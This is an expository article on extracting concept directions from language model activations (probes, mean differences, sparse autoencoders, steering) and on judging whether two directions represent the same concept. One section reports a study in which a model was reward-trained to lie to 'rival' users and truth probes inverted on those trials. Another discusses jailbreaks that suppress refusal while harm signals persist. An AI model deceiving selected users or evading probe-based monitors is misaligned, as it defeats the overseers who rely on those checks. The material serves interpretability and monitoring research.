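# Criteria for deciding whether two extracted directions represent the same concept

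## How directions are extracted, and what it can mean to call two of them the same

A large language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers encode. Much of this work builds on the idea that a concept such as honesty or refusal may correspond to a direction, a fixed way in which the whole list of numbers shifts when the concept is present. Researchers have extracted directions, represented as vectors, for more than a thousand concepts, using several methods and many different sets of example texts. Two teams looking for the same concept hardly ever end up with the same vector. Whether their vectors should still count as the same concept depends on whether people are using them to detect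 the concept, to change a model's behaviour, or to argue about how the model works.

### Concepts as directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the computation as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector x, its embedding, and every layer adds two terms to it:

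x̃ = x + Attention(x at this token and earlier ones)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one token at a time. The running sum is called the residual stream. At one layer and one token position, it is a vector h with d entries, where d is typically several thousand. A direction is a unit vector in that space, proposed as the representation of a concept at that layer.

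The idea that networks represent features as directions is older than transformers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors support approximate arithmetic. For example, adding the offset from "man" to "woman" to the vector for "king" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues with popularising the modern version. They also distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, on which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models represent on a circle and therefore in two dimensions. So it makes sense to ask whether two directions match only for concepts that are plausibly represented by a single direction.

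### Four ways to get a vector

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Collect activations from examples that have the concept and from examples that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

v = mean of h (concept present) − mean of h (concept absent)

Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each token of the fixed template text that follows the user's instruction in a chat. They kept the candidate vector that best switched refusal off and on in validation prompts while changing little else. Their "refusal direction" is therefore a mean difference selected for its effect on behaviour.

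The choice of the "absent" group matters as much as the choice of the group that shows the concept. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write contrasting stories for 1,036 concepts, and they treat each direction as defined by both a concept and its opposite. Contrasting honesty with deception need not give the same vector as contrasting intellectual honesty about one's limits with overclaiming, though a reader might call both "honesty".

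A logistic probe uses the same labelled activations for prediction. It converts an activation into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

and a training procedure adjusts the weights w and the offset b so as to minimise the average of −log p on examples with the concept and −log(1 − p) on the rest. Scaled to length one, w is the probe's direction. The training rewards whatever separates the groups reliably, which need not be the line between their averages, so w and the mean difference generally part ways.

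In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) construct a direction they call a reading vector. They put each text into a template that raises the concept, for instance one that asks for the amount of truthfulness in an answer, and record the activation at the last token. They then pair the texts, possibly at random, subtract one activation from the other within each pair, and scale every difference to length one. The reading vector is the first principal component of these differences, the unit vector along which they vary most. Since v and −v capture equal variance, labelled examples are needed to choose the sign. For behaviours such as lying, each pair contrasts an instruction to act as an honest person with an instruction to act as a dishonest person.

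*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of these contrastive methods can fail. A principal component keeps only the dominant axis, so if two programs differ more in length or formatting than in correctness, the method discards the axis that represents correctness. A mean difference mixes every property that systematically separates the two groups into one vector.

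A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rebuilds each activation from a large stock of units, called latents, of which only a few may be active at once. For latent number j,

zⱼ = σ(eⱼ·h + bⱼ), and the rebuilt activation is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c,

where σ sets weak inputs to zero and c is a constant offset. The encoder vector eⱼ determines when the latent is active. The decoder vector dⱼ is what the latent then contributes. Afterwards a person or another language model inspects the texts on which the latent is active and gives it a name. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, use the encoder vector to detect a concept and the decoder vector to steer towards it. "The direction" of an SAE latent is thus an ambiguous phrase until one picks one of the two.

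The methods that produce these vectors have different goals: a difference between averages, accurate prediction, maximal variance, and sparse reconstruction. Mathematically, their outputs need not coincide. Even so, researchers commonly treat the vectors as one kind of thing. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes its method as agnostic about whether its concept directions come from SAEs, contrastive prompts or probes. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use the name "concept activation vectors" for the outputs of the same methods in image models. The shared name is convenient and harmless for running a benchmark.

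### Steering and ablation

Once a researcher has a unit vector v, there are two standard ways to intervene with it while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + a·v

Ablation removes the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − v(v·h)

After ablation the component is exactly zero, since v·h′ = v·h − (v·v)(v·h) and v·v = 1.

The formulas leave out choices about how to scale the vector and where to apply it. Arditi and colleagues steer with the mean difference at its original length, at all token positions but only in the layer it came from, whereas they ablate at every layer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) normalises the vector, then multiplies it by a strength. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, scale the steering vector to the length of the activation it acts on. A steering coefficient of 2 may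 therefore change activations far more in one paper than in another.

Steering depends on a vector's sign and length, but ablation depends on neither. Replacing v with −v reverses steering and leaves ablation unchanged, so v and −v are the same direction for ablation but not for steering. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, using the refusal direction as their example. One experiment used the refusal direction as a displacement with a definite length, and another used it as a line through the origin. Both uses are legitimate, but problems arise when researchers draw conclusions about "the direction" as if both were evidence about one mathematical object.

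*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) also warns that ablation may not leave the activation anywhere meaningful. For example, if the average component along v is 5 for harmless prompts and 9 for harmful ones, ablation sets the component to 0 for both, which is typical of neither group. An activation with the component removed may therefore differ from one where the concept is absent.

### Five claims that two vectors are the same

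Two vectors v and w from the same model may each be described in some paper as the direction for a given concept. In the simplest sense, they are the same direction if they lie on one line, meaning that w = c·v for some nonzero number c, with c positive if the sign matters. Their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is then 1 or −1. One can check this without running the model.

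Even this geometric claim presupposes the ordinary geometry of the residual stream. Yao and colleagues point out that a mean difference is a displacement between activations, while a probe's weights are a readout, a rule for turning an activation into a number. If we re-express every activation h as Ah, for an invertible matrix A, a displacement v becomes Av, but a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A applied to w) to give the same scores. These transformations change every direction in the same way only when A is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform change of scale. Software stores both objects as arrays of d numbers and will compute a cosine between them, but the cosine between a probe and a mean difference is meaningful only if one takes that ordinary geometry as given.

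Alternatively, v and w may give the same scores on some set of texts. For every text x in the set, v·h(x) and w·h(x) agree, perhaps up to scale and a constant, or at least rank the texts in the same order. This condition is much weaker than lying on one line. For example, if v = (1, 0), w = (1, 3), and the second coordinate of h is 4 for every text in the set, the two scores always differ by exactly 12. The vectors are then indistinguishable as detectors on that set, although their cosine is only 0.32. In practice, the differences among 256 activations span at most 255 dimensions. In a residual stream of width 4,096, w can therefore differ from v along at least 3,841 dimensions without changing how it separates those 256 examples.

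Two directions v and w are the same in effect if steering the model by adding a·v changes its output in the same way as adding b·w. Testing this requires choosing which outputs to compare and how to match the strengths a and b. Sadeghi and Becker match strengths by how much each vector disturbs the model on unrelated text, so that a vector doesn't seem more effective just because it is more disruptive. Two vectors can also produce the same effect through different mechanisms. For example, one might make the model treat a request as dangerous, while another might trigger the refusal directly.

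To rule out different routes one needs a stronger claim, namely that v and w stand for one variable in the model's computation: a quantity that earlier layers work out from the input and later layers use to produce the output. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and note that a successful probe is evidence of formation alone. A test of use takes the value along v from one prompt and inserts it into the model's run on another:

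h′ = h_base + v(v·h_source − v·h_base)

If v and w stand for the same variable, they are causally interchangeable, meaning that either can replace the other in such interventions without changing what the model then does. Zou and colleagues describe two related kinds of evidence about a single vector. In a termination experiment, researchers remove the corresponding activity and check whether performance drops, which gives evidence on whether the activity is necessary. In a recovery experiment, they restore the activity after removing it, which gives evidence on whether it is sufficient.

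The last claim is that v and w deserve the same human label. This claim is about meaning, and it is easy to assume without noticing. Lee and colleagues give "gender" as an example. One line of work studies the step from "king" to "queen", and another studies gender bias in sentences about people such as nurses. Both report a gender feature, but the two features may have little else in common. Similarly, Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors they call refusal directions might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no neat description.

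If v and w are the same vector at the same layer, they also give the same scores, have the same effects and represent the same variable. None of these matches is enough to show that the vectors are identical. A shared label does not guarantee similar geometry or behaviour, and two teams may label vectors on the same line differently because they looked at different examples.

### One refusal direction, two recipes

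Two refusal directions can share a name and a formula but be computed from different contrasts. Arditi and colleagues subtract the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) describes its method as following that work and also computes a difference of means, but between prompts that the model refused and prompts that it did not refuse.

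Suppose a toy model's activation has two coordinates, each 0 or 1. The first is whether the request is harmful, and the second is whether the model is about to refuse. If the model refuses every harmful prompt in the data and answers every harmless one, the harmful-minus-harmless recipe gives (1, 1). If the same share of refused and answered prompts are harmful, the refused-minus-answered recipe gives (0, 1).

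| Prompt | Activation (harm, refusal) | Score with (1, 1) | Score with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless, answered | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, answered | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, refused | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The vectors (0, 1) and (1, 1) point in different directions, with a cosine of 0.71. They still rank every example identically when the data contains only harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers. Their rankings differ once the data also includes a harmful prompt that the model answers and a harmless one that it refuses, because only (0, 1) gives these two prompts different scores.

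Now suppose that later layers use the refusal coordinate to decide whether to refuse, and use the harm coordinate only to answer the question "is this request dangerous?" Adding either vector to a harmless prompt raises the refusal coordinate by 1, and the model refuses. The two vectors therefore have equal effects on refusal rates, but only (1, 1) changes the model's answer about danger, so they cannot represent the same variable. Their effects also differ under ablation. If (1, 1) is scaled to unit length and ablated from the harmful prompt that the model answered, the activation changes from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), which no prompt in this example produces. Ablating (0, 1) leaves the same activation unchanged.

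### What a verdict is relative to

In the miniature, we could decide whether two directions were the same only after fixing the data and the outputs of interest. Lee and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of a linear representation. A feature f is linearly represented at location l in a model M, over a distribution D of inputs, if some linear readout predicts f with an average loss over D of at most ε. Changing the model, location, feature, distribution or ε may change whether a feature meets this definition, so a comparison of two vectors also depends on all five.

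Location means both layer and token position. Yao and colleagues argue that comparing vectors from different layers requires an explicit map from one layer's activations to the other's. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so one can compute a cosine between a vector from layer 10 and one from layer 20 without specifying a map. But they argue that reusing the coordinates unchanged is itself a choice of map, and usually an undefended one. Token position also varies. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* takes the activation at the last prompt token in one model and at the fifth token from the end in another, while Scherbakov and colleagues average over all the tokens of a story after the first fifty. These choices can yield different vectors even when the texts and formula are identical.

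Any criterion for calling two directions the same needs some tolerance, because researchers estimate directions from finite samples. Repeating the extraction with new examples of the same concept gives a slightly different vector, so without any tolerance, almost every direction would count as different from its own re-estimate. Researchers have to choose how much difference to allow, and a sensible choice starts from how much these repeated estimates vary.

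Whether two directions represent the same concept also depends on how broadly concepts are defined. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits a single mean difference for unsafe content into finer directions, including one for the language of emotional grooming and manipulation and one for language about explosives. Someone building a general filter for unsafe text can reasonably treat these two as the same concept, but someone studying what a model knows about bombs needs to keep them separate. They can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the concepts are the same, because one is using a broader definition than the other.

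Similarity within a tolerance, unlike identity, is not transitive. A can be close enough to B, and B to C, without A being close enough to C, because two small angles can add up to one that exceeds the tolerance. If one team matches its honesty vector to a published truthfulness vector, and a second team matches the truthfulness vector to one for factual accuracy, nobody has yet shown that the honesty and factual accuracy vectors match. Finding out requires comparing those two directly. Lying on one line and giving equal scores on fixed data are transitive in their exact forms. So is the equivalence that Yao and colleagues propose, in which researchers declare beforehand which transformations of the activations count as mere changes of description.

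## When the extraction data cannot tell two concepts apart

If we remove the two prompts on which harm and refusal do not coincide from the previous section's toy model, only harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers remain. The harmful-minus-harmless and refused-minus-answered directions are then both (1, 1), so they pass every test of sameness. The toy model still has a separate coordinate for harm and for refusal, so this match does not show that the model treats them as one concept.

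Two candidate labels are aliased when they agree on every example used for extraction. A difference of means uses a label only to sort the examples into two groups, and a logistic probe's loss uses it only as a list of 0s and 1s. If "harmful" and "refused" produce the same list, the computation is the same for both, and comparing the resulting vectors cannot show what they represent. Adding more examples on which the labels agree doesn't help. The same problem arises when naming an SAE latent if every text that activates it is both harmful and refused.

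### A game with an ally and a rival

Linear probes for truth are a candidate tool for catching deceptive models, but such a probe sometimes scores below chance on a model trained to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) presents a game in which this can happen through aliasing alone, when the extraction data cannot tell truth apart from another concept. A below-chance score therefore does not establish that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

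The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, it replies with one of two letters, and the prompt reassigns the letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so the letter alone carries no information about the bit. Each trial has a truth label (the secret bit) and a prescribed-answer label (the value the model is supposed to report).

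| Speaker | Secret bit (truth) | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials the two labels are identical, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted there are the same probe. On rival trials the labels are opposites. This fixes how the probe's two scores must be related. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting one half, so 0.5 is chance. Write s₁ for the probe's score on a random rival trial whose secret bit is 1, and s₀ for its score on one whose bit is 0. Then

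AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₀ = s₁)

The second line swaps s₁ and s₀ because the positive examples for the prescribed answer are exactly the trials whose bit is 0. The two lines cover every outcome once, so they sum to 1. This holds for any model and layer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, with rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. By the identity above, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Truth probes fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations in all three runs, so the truth was still linearly decodable.

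The mixed-fit probe differs from a sign-reversed ally-fit probe. A reversed probe would get the ally trials wrong if it tracked the prescribed answer, and in four reward-trained models the mixed-fit and ally-fit directions had a final-layer cosine of only 0.53 to 0.59. The mixed-fit probe also cannot match the truth by using a fixed weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role, because its score would have to rise with the prescribed answer on ally trials and fall with it on rival trials.

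A probe fit on aliased labels does not have to fail on rival trials. In the models where the ally-fit probe inverted at the final layer, it often ranked rival trials perfectly by truth at earlier layers. In versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B that had learned to give every rival the same answer, ally-fit AUROCs for truth were 0.815 and 0.969. Which label the probe tracks seems to depend on what is easy to read from the activations at that layer. The identity also does not show that the inverted probe reads the prescribed answer. A model that plays the game without errors always gives the prescribed answer, so the probe may equally be reading the answer the model is about to give.

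Some of the improvement from 0.006 to 1.000 might come from extra data, since the mixed-fit probes trained on 700 examples and the ally-fit probes on about 350, and Jayabahu ran no comparison at equal size. Mixed fitting also needs rival trials with known truth labels, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have. And because the prompt states the bit, the mixed-fit probe may be reading a copy of the bit carried forward from the input rather than something the model worked out.

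To test this last possibility, Jayabahu wrote prompts that gave the lengths of two queues and a rule for turning the comparison into a bit. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed-fit probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but it stayed at chance on the inferred bit through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model in the experiments learned to deceive reliably about an inferred bit, so the striking contrast holds only for a bit stated in the prompt. Steering the reward-trained Gemma along the mixed-fit direction made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful at the strengths tested, so even a perfect readout here is not evidence that the model uses the direction.

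### Refitted and frozen probes

Aliasing also complicates comparisons across prompts, checkpoints or models. A researcher can refit the probe in each condition, or fit it once and apply the frozen vector in all of them. If a refitted probe's score changes, the cause may be a change in the activations or in the probe.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions for handling rivals, without changing its weights. A single truth probe, fitted on one reference wording and frozen, had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14. Probes refitted for each wording ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, but given the frozen probe's results, their low scores are weak evidence that some wordings disrupt the model's representation of truth. For the wording with the largest gap, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival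 trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

Both probes had passed the check that most papers report, accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. That check cannot separate the two readings, because they are aliased in the held-out ally trials just as they are in the ally trials used for fitting. Matching conditions on behaviour did not remove the problem. Two wordings under which the model lied to rivals about 80% of the time gave refitted AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

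Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. A frozen probe tests whether one particular vector still works on a new task, while a refitted probe tests whether some vector does. When Jayabahu froze mixed-fit probes from the stated-bit task and applied them to the inferred-bit task, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results, which seems right because a large gap between them is a warning that the fitting data do not settle which concept the probe represents.

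### Harmfulness and refusal

The toy model's problem also arises with refusal directions in real models. A researcher who contrasts harmful with harmless prompts is usually also contrasting prompts the model refuses with prompts it answers. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions, both harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

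Zhao and colleagues first averaged the activations for refused harmful instructions and for accepted harmless ones, at two token positions. They then measured which average the exceptions, accepted harmful and refused harmless instructions, were closer to. At the last token of the user's instruction, the exceptions were closer to the average for instructions that matched them in harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template text that closes the user's turn, they were closer to the average for instructions that the model had likewise accepted or refused. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

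Arditi and colleagues extracted their refusal direction from the template tokens after the instruction. If Zhao and colleagues are right about those tokens, "refusal" was a good name for that direction, even though the harmful-minus-harmless contrast would have supported "harm" equally well.

Clustering alone doesn't prove that the two directions represent different concepts, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The later position might also encode harmfulness, and the model might accept some harmful instructions because it has misjudged them by then. Ordinary steering doesn't resolve this, because adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless instructions. Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which judging a prompt harmful and refusing it would lead to different words.

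Their reply inversion task addresses this by appending a question to the user's prompt. The question asks whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model should reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. When the prompt is about baking a cake, the model replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". When the prompt is about making a bomb, the model replies "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the reply to "No". The two directions thus push the reply in opposite ways, even though they have the same effect on refusals.

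The distinction matters because some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on the harmfulness signal in the model Qwen2. It was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions. If such training spreads, the exceptions this experiment relied on may become harder to find.

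In the inversion task, adding the refusal direction to the bomb prompt also produces "No", which taken literally means that the bomb is harmless. Zhao and colleagues plausibly conclude that the direction triggers words that express refusal, whatever the question. If so, it is unclear how much of a "refusal" direction represents the decision to refuse and how much represents words such as "No" and "Sorry".

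### The meaning of an answer or its letter

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of concern on multiple-choice answers. Each example in its main dataset, NormBank, describes a behaviour in a setting, and the model classifies the behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. During extraction, the options are always A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The steering vector is a difference of means at the last token before the answer, after the model has read the options. A vector meant to point from "taboo" to "expected" might therefore just point from A to C.

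Gao and colleagues kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now stands for "expected" and C for "normal", a vector that represents the meaning should favour A, and one that represents the old letter should favour C. They measured how much the vector raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to the answer it was meant to steer away from, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. The average gain was 4.63 with the original lettering. Under the five other assignments, the gain was still 3.00 to 4.13 for the old letters, but ranged from −0.97 to 2.18 for the answers that now carried the intended meanings.

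They also changed the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The vector's effect depended more on the symbol's place in its sequence (third for C, Z and 3) than on the option's row on the page, though the effect was weaker with the new symbols.

The vector did not always follow the letters. In tests that also varied row order and symbols, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter, while the other three models did the reverse. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average over models favoured meaning under every reassignment, though that test used different layers and steering strengths. A vector built from lettered answers may therefore follow either the letters or their meaning, and tests that use only the original letters cannot show which.

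Gao and colleagues then located the part of the steering vector that changed the model's preference among the letters A, B and C. For each model, they found a small set of dimensions, between 4 and 16, along which a change in the activation most affects this preference. The part of the steering vector inside those dimensions had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest had 84.6% of the squared length and kept 1.0% of the effect. Cosine similarity with a component is the square root of its share of the squared length, so the whole vector has a cosine of about 0.92 with the part that has almost no letter effect and about 0.39 with the part that produces nearly all of it.

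Extracting the vector earlier, before the options appear, removed about 98% of the letter effect, but the resulting vector hardly steered towards the meaning either. Extracting one vector under each of the six letter assignments and averaging them worked better, because no letter goes with any one meaning in the combined data. This reduced the letter's advantage over the meaning in all four models. The meaning had the stronger effect in Llama and Gemma, while the letter kept a slight advantage in Mistral. Under the original lettering, the averaged vector gained much less than the original vector (1.255 against 4.624), so choosing between them by that score would have meant keeping the worse one.

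### Accurate probes that miss their concept

Perfect aliasing is an extreme case. More often, another property accompanies the concept in most but not all examples. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) examined this in ResNet50, an image classifier, using 148 everyday objects.

For each object, such as a horse, they trained a probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 horseless images that the probe had mistaken for horses, and trained a second probe to separate those mistakes from ordinary horseless images. The second probe had no horses in its training data. Across the 148 objects, the second probes still detected the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard probes. The average cosine between the two probes for the same object was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

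That experiment is a little less damning than it looks. The mistaken images are the original probe's false positives, so they lie on its positive side, and a classifier trained to pick them out will tend to recover something like the original vector. Selecting images this way can therefore pass on some information about real horses.

The other test in the paper avoids this objection. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept the object in each image but replaced the background with a random one. Average probe accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551, where 0.5 is chance, and accuracy with mean differences fell from 0.804 to 0.535. A drop this large is hard to explain unless the vectors relied heavily on scenery, though pasted backgrounds may also confuse the network for other reasons. Probes trained to match the outline of the object started lower, at 0.633, and fell only to 0.590.

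Mean differences and probes respond differently to counterexamples. If 99 of 100 horse images show a pasture, one horse on a beach makes up only a hundredth of the average. A probe can adjust its boundary to fit the beach image, and in these experiments the standard probes became more accurate as the training set grew, while the mean differences did not. For a mean difference, exceptions therefore have to be common enough to balance the groups.

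### Building examples on which the labels disagree

How many such examples a dataset contains is sometimes easy to calculate. A direction built from paired instructions to be honest or to deceive, like that of Zou and colleagues, might represent "told to deceive" or "lying", a distinction that will matter for honesty probes in settings where the user expects lies. Suppose the deceptive instruction always calls for a lie, and let d_honest and d_deceptive be the fractions of answers that are lies under each instruction. With equal numbers of both, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree at the rate

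γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

The label for which instruction the model received and the label for whether it lied agree whenever the model obeys the instruction. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% of the time when told to deceive. The labels therefore agreed on 78.5% of trials (γ = 0.785), and the other fifth or so could separate them. Gemma-2-9B always obeyed, so γ was 1 and no trial could separate the labels.

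A researcher needs 25 / (1 − γ) trials to expect at least 25 disagreements. That is 100 trials when γ is 0.75 and 2,500 when it is 0.99. When γ is 1, no number of trials is enough and the researcher has to change the design, as Gao and colleagues did by reassigning the letters. An instruction is therefore hardest to distinguish from the instructed behaviour in obedient models.

Before comparing two directions, a researcher should list the labels that could fit each extraction set and build examples on which those labels disagree. These examples should at least go in the test set, with enough of each kind to measure an AUROC. Where the true labels are known, the examples should also go in the extraction data, in balanced numbers if the method is a difference of means. This separates the concept only from alternatives that someone has thought of. Without such examples, though, a high cosine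 similarity between a "harmfulness" vector and a "refusal" vector may mean only that both teams collected the same kind of prompts.

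## Cosine similarity and where to set a threshold

Researchers have to decide how high a cosine similarity counts as a match, even when the extraction data separate harm from refusal, or an answer's meaning from its letter. A cosine of 0.6 can come from two noisy estimates of one direction or from two clean estimates of different directions. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know the cosine they would get between unrelated vectors and between two estimates of the same concept's direction.

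### Chance level

The cosine similarity between a fixed unit vector v and a uniformly random unit vector w in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that v lies along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of w. By symmetry, each coordinate of w has a mean of 0, and its square averages 1/d because the d squares sum to 1. In a residual stream of width 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

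At this width, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so it is very unlikely to arise by chance. The overlap is still small, because projecting either vector onto the other keeps only 1% of its squared length.

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) compare vectors meant to make a model acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a hint in the prompt. They treat any cosine beyond ±0.05 as more than three standard deviations from chance. That is correct at width 4,096, but at 2,560, the smallest width they used, ±0.05 is only about 2.5 standard deviations from chance. Exceeding such a low threshold shows only that two vectors are related somehow, and a shared sentence format could be enough to cause that.

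The formula also assumes that every direction is equally likely, but activations vary much more along some directions than others. If nearly all the variation were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the cosine similarity between random directions would have a standard deviation of about 1/√100, or 0.1, regardless of the residual stream's width. Shuffling the labels in each dataset and extracting the directions again gives a fairer baseline, because the new directions represent no concept but still reflect how the activations vary.

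### Split-half agreement

At the other end, the natural reference is the cosine between two estimates of the same direction made from separate halves of the data. Suppose each estimate is the true difference s plus independent noise, so that v₁ = s + e₁ and v₂ = s + e₂. In a space of thousands of dimensions, with noise spread over many of them, the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to s and to each other. The dot product v₁·v₂ is then about |s|², and each estimate has a squared length of about |s|² + |e|², so

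cos(v₁, v₂) ≈ |s|² / (|s|² + |e|²)

If two teams estimate the same direction, and each team's vector contains independent noise with the same norm as the signal, the expected cosine between their vectors is about 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 may therefore be the best match their data allow.

Statisticians have long corrected correlations for this kind of noise, and *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a correction from the same signal-plus-noise model. The version in *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) is easy to apply:

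observed value = true value × √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning how well each would agree with a repeat of itself. Cosines follow the same rule under the noise model above. Split-half agreement r compares directions that are each extracted from half the data, so it understates the reliability of a direction extracted from all of it. The Spearman–Brown formula, ρ = 2r/(1 + r), corrects for this and converts a split-half cosine of 0.5 into a reliability of 0.67.

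*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a different measure, the cosine between each example's activation difference and the mean of all the differences. This cosine can be low even when the direction is stable. If 100 differences of unit length have an average cosine of 0.1 with one another, each has a cosine of about 0.33 with their mean. But if the examples are split into two halves, the means of the halves have a cosine of about 0.85 with each other, because averaging cancels most of what differs between examples.

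Some methods give different vectors when rerun on the same data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes steering vectors trained directly for tasks such as learning which function a codename stands for. Retraining on the same function with different random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. With such a method, a low cosine between two teams' vectors is hardly evidence that the teams found different concepts.

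### Emotion directions in a speech model

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) compares emotion directions with each other in Moshi, an open speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli fed Moshi recordings of ten speakers sounding angry, happy, sad, surprised or neutral, and defined each emotion's direction as the mean activation for that emotion minus the mean for neutral speech. Kuli also computed each direction twice, once from five of the speakers and once from the other five, to measure how well the two versions agree.

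At layer 24, angry had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, while happy had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. A threshold of 0.55 would count angry and surprise as the same concept, but a threshold of 0.7, which some researchers use to match SAE latents, would fail to match angry with itself. Sad was clearly separate, since its cosine with itself was at least 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

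If two estimates of the surprise direction match about as closely as two estimates of the angry direction do, the noise-corrected cosine between surprise and angry is 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92. The 0.05 gap between 0.65 and 0.60 may also depend on how the speakers are grouped. Ten speakers can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and repeating the comparison over all of them would show how much the gap varies.

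Directions for different emotions also looked more alike when Kuli built them all from the same ten speakers. About a third of that similarity disappeared when the compared directions had no speakers in common. Kuli attributes this third to speaker identity, but some of it may have other causes, because directions from five speakers are noisier and directions from all ten subtract the same neutral recordings.

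Kuli then steered Moshi with each direction while it spoke 720 emotionally neutral sentences, and used a separate classifier to score how strongly the speech expressed each emotion.

| Steered towards | Lead of self-agreement over nearest other emotion | Score for that emotion | Score of real speech | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 0.58 | 0.650 | 0.448 | happy, 0.037 |
| Angry | 0.05 | 0.177 | 0.717 | happy, 0.328 |
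| Surprise | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.136 | 0.458 | happy, 0.463 |
| Happy | 0.01 | 0.481 | 0.633 | surprise, 0.276 |

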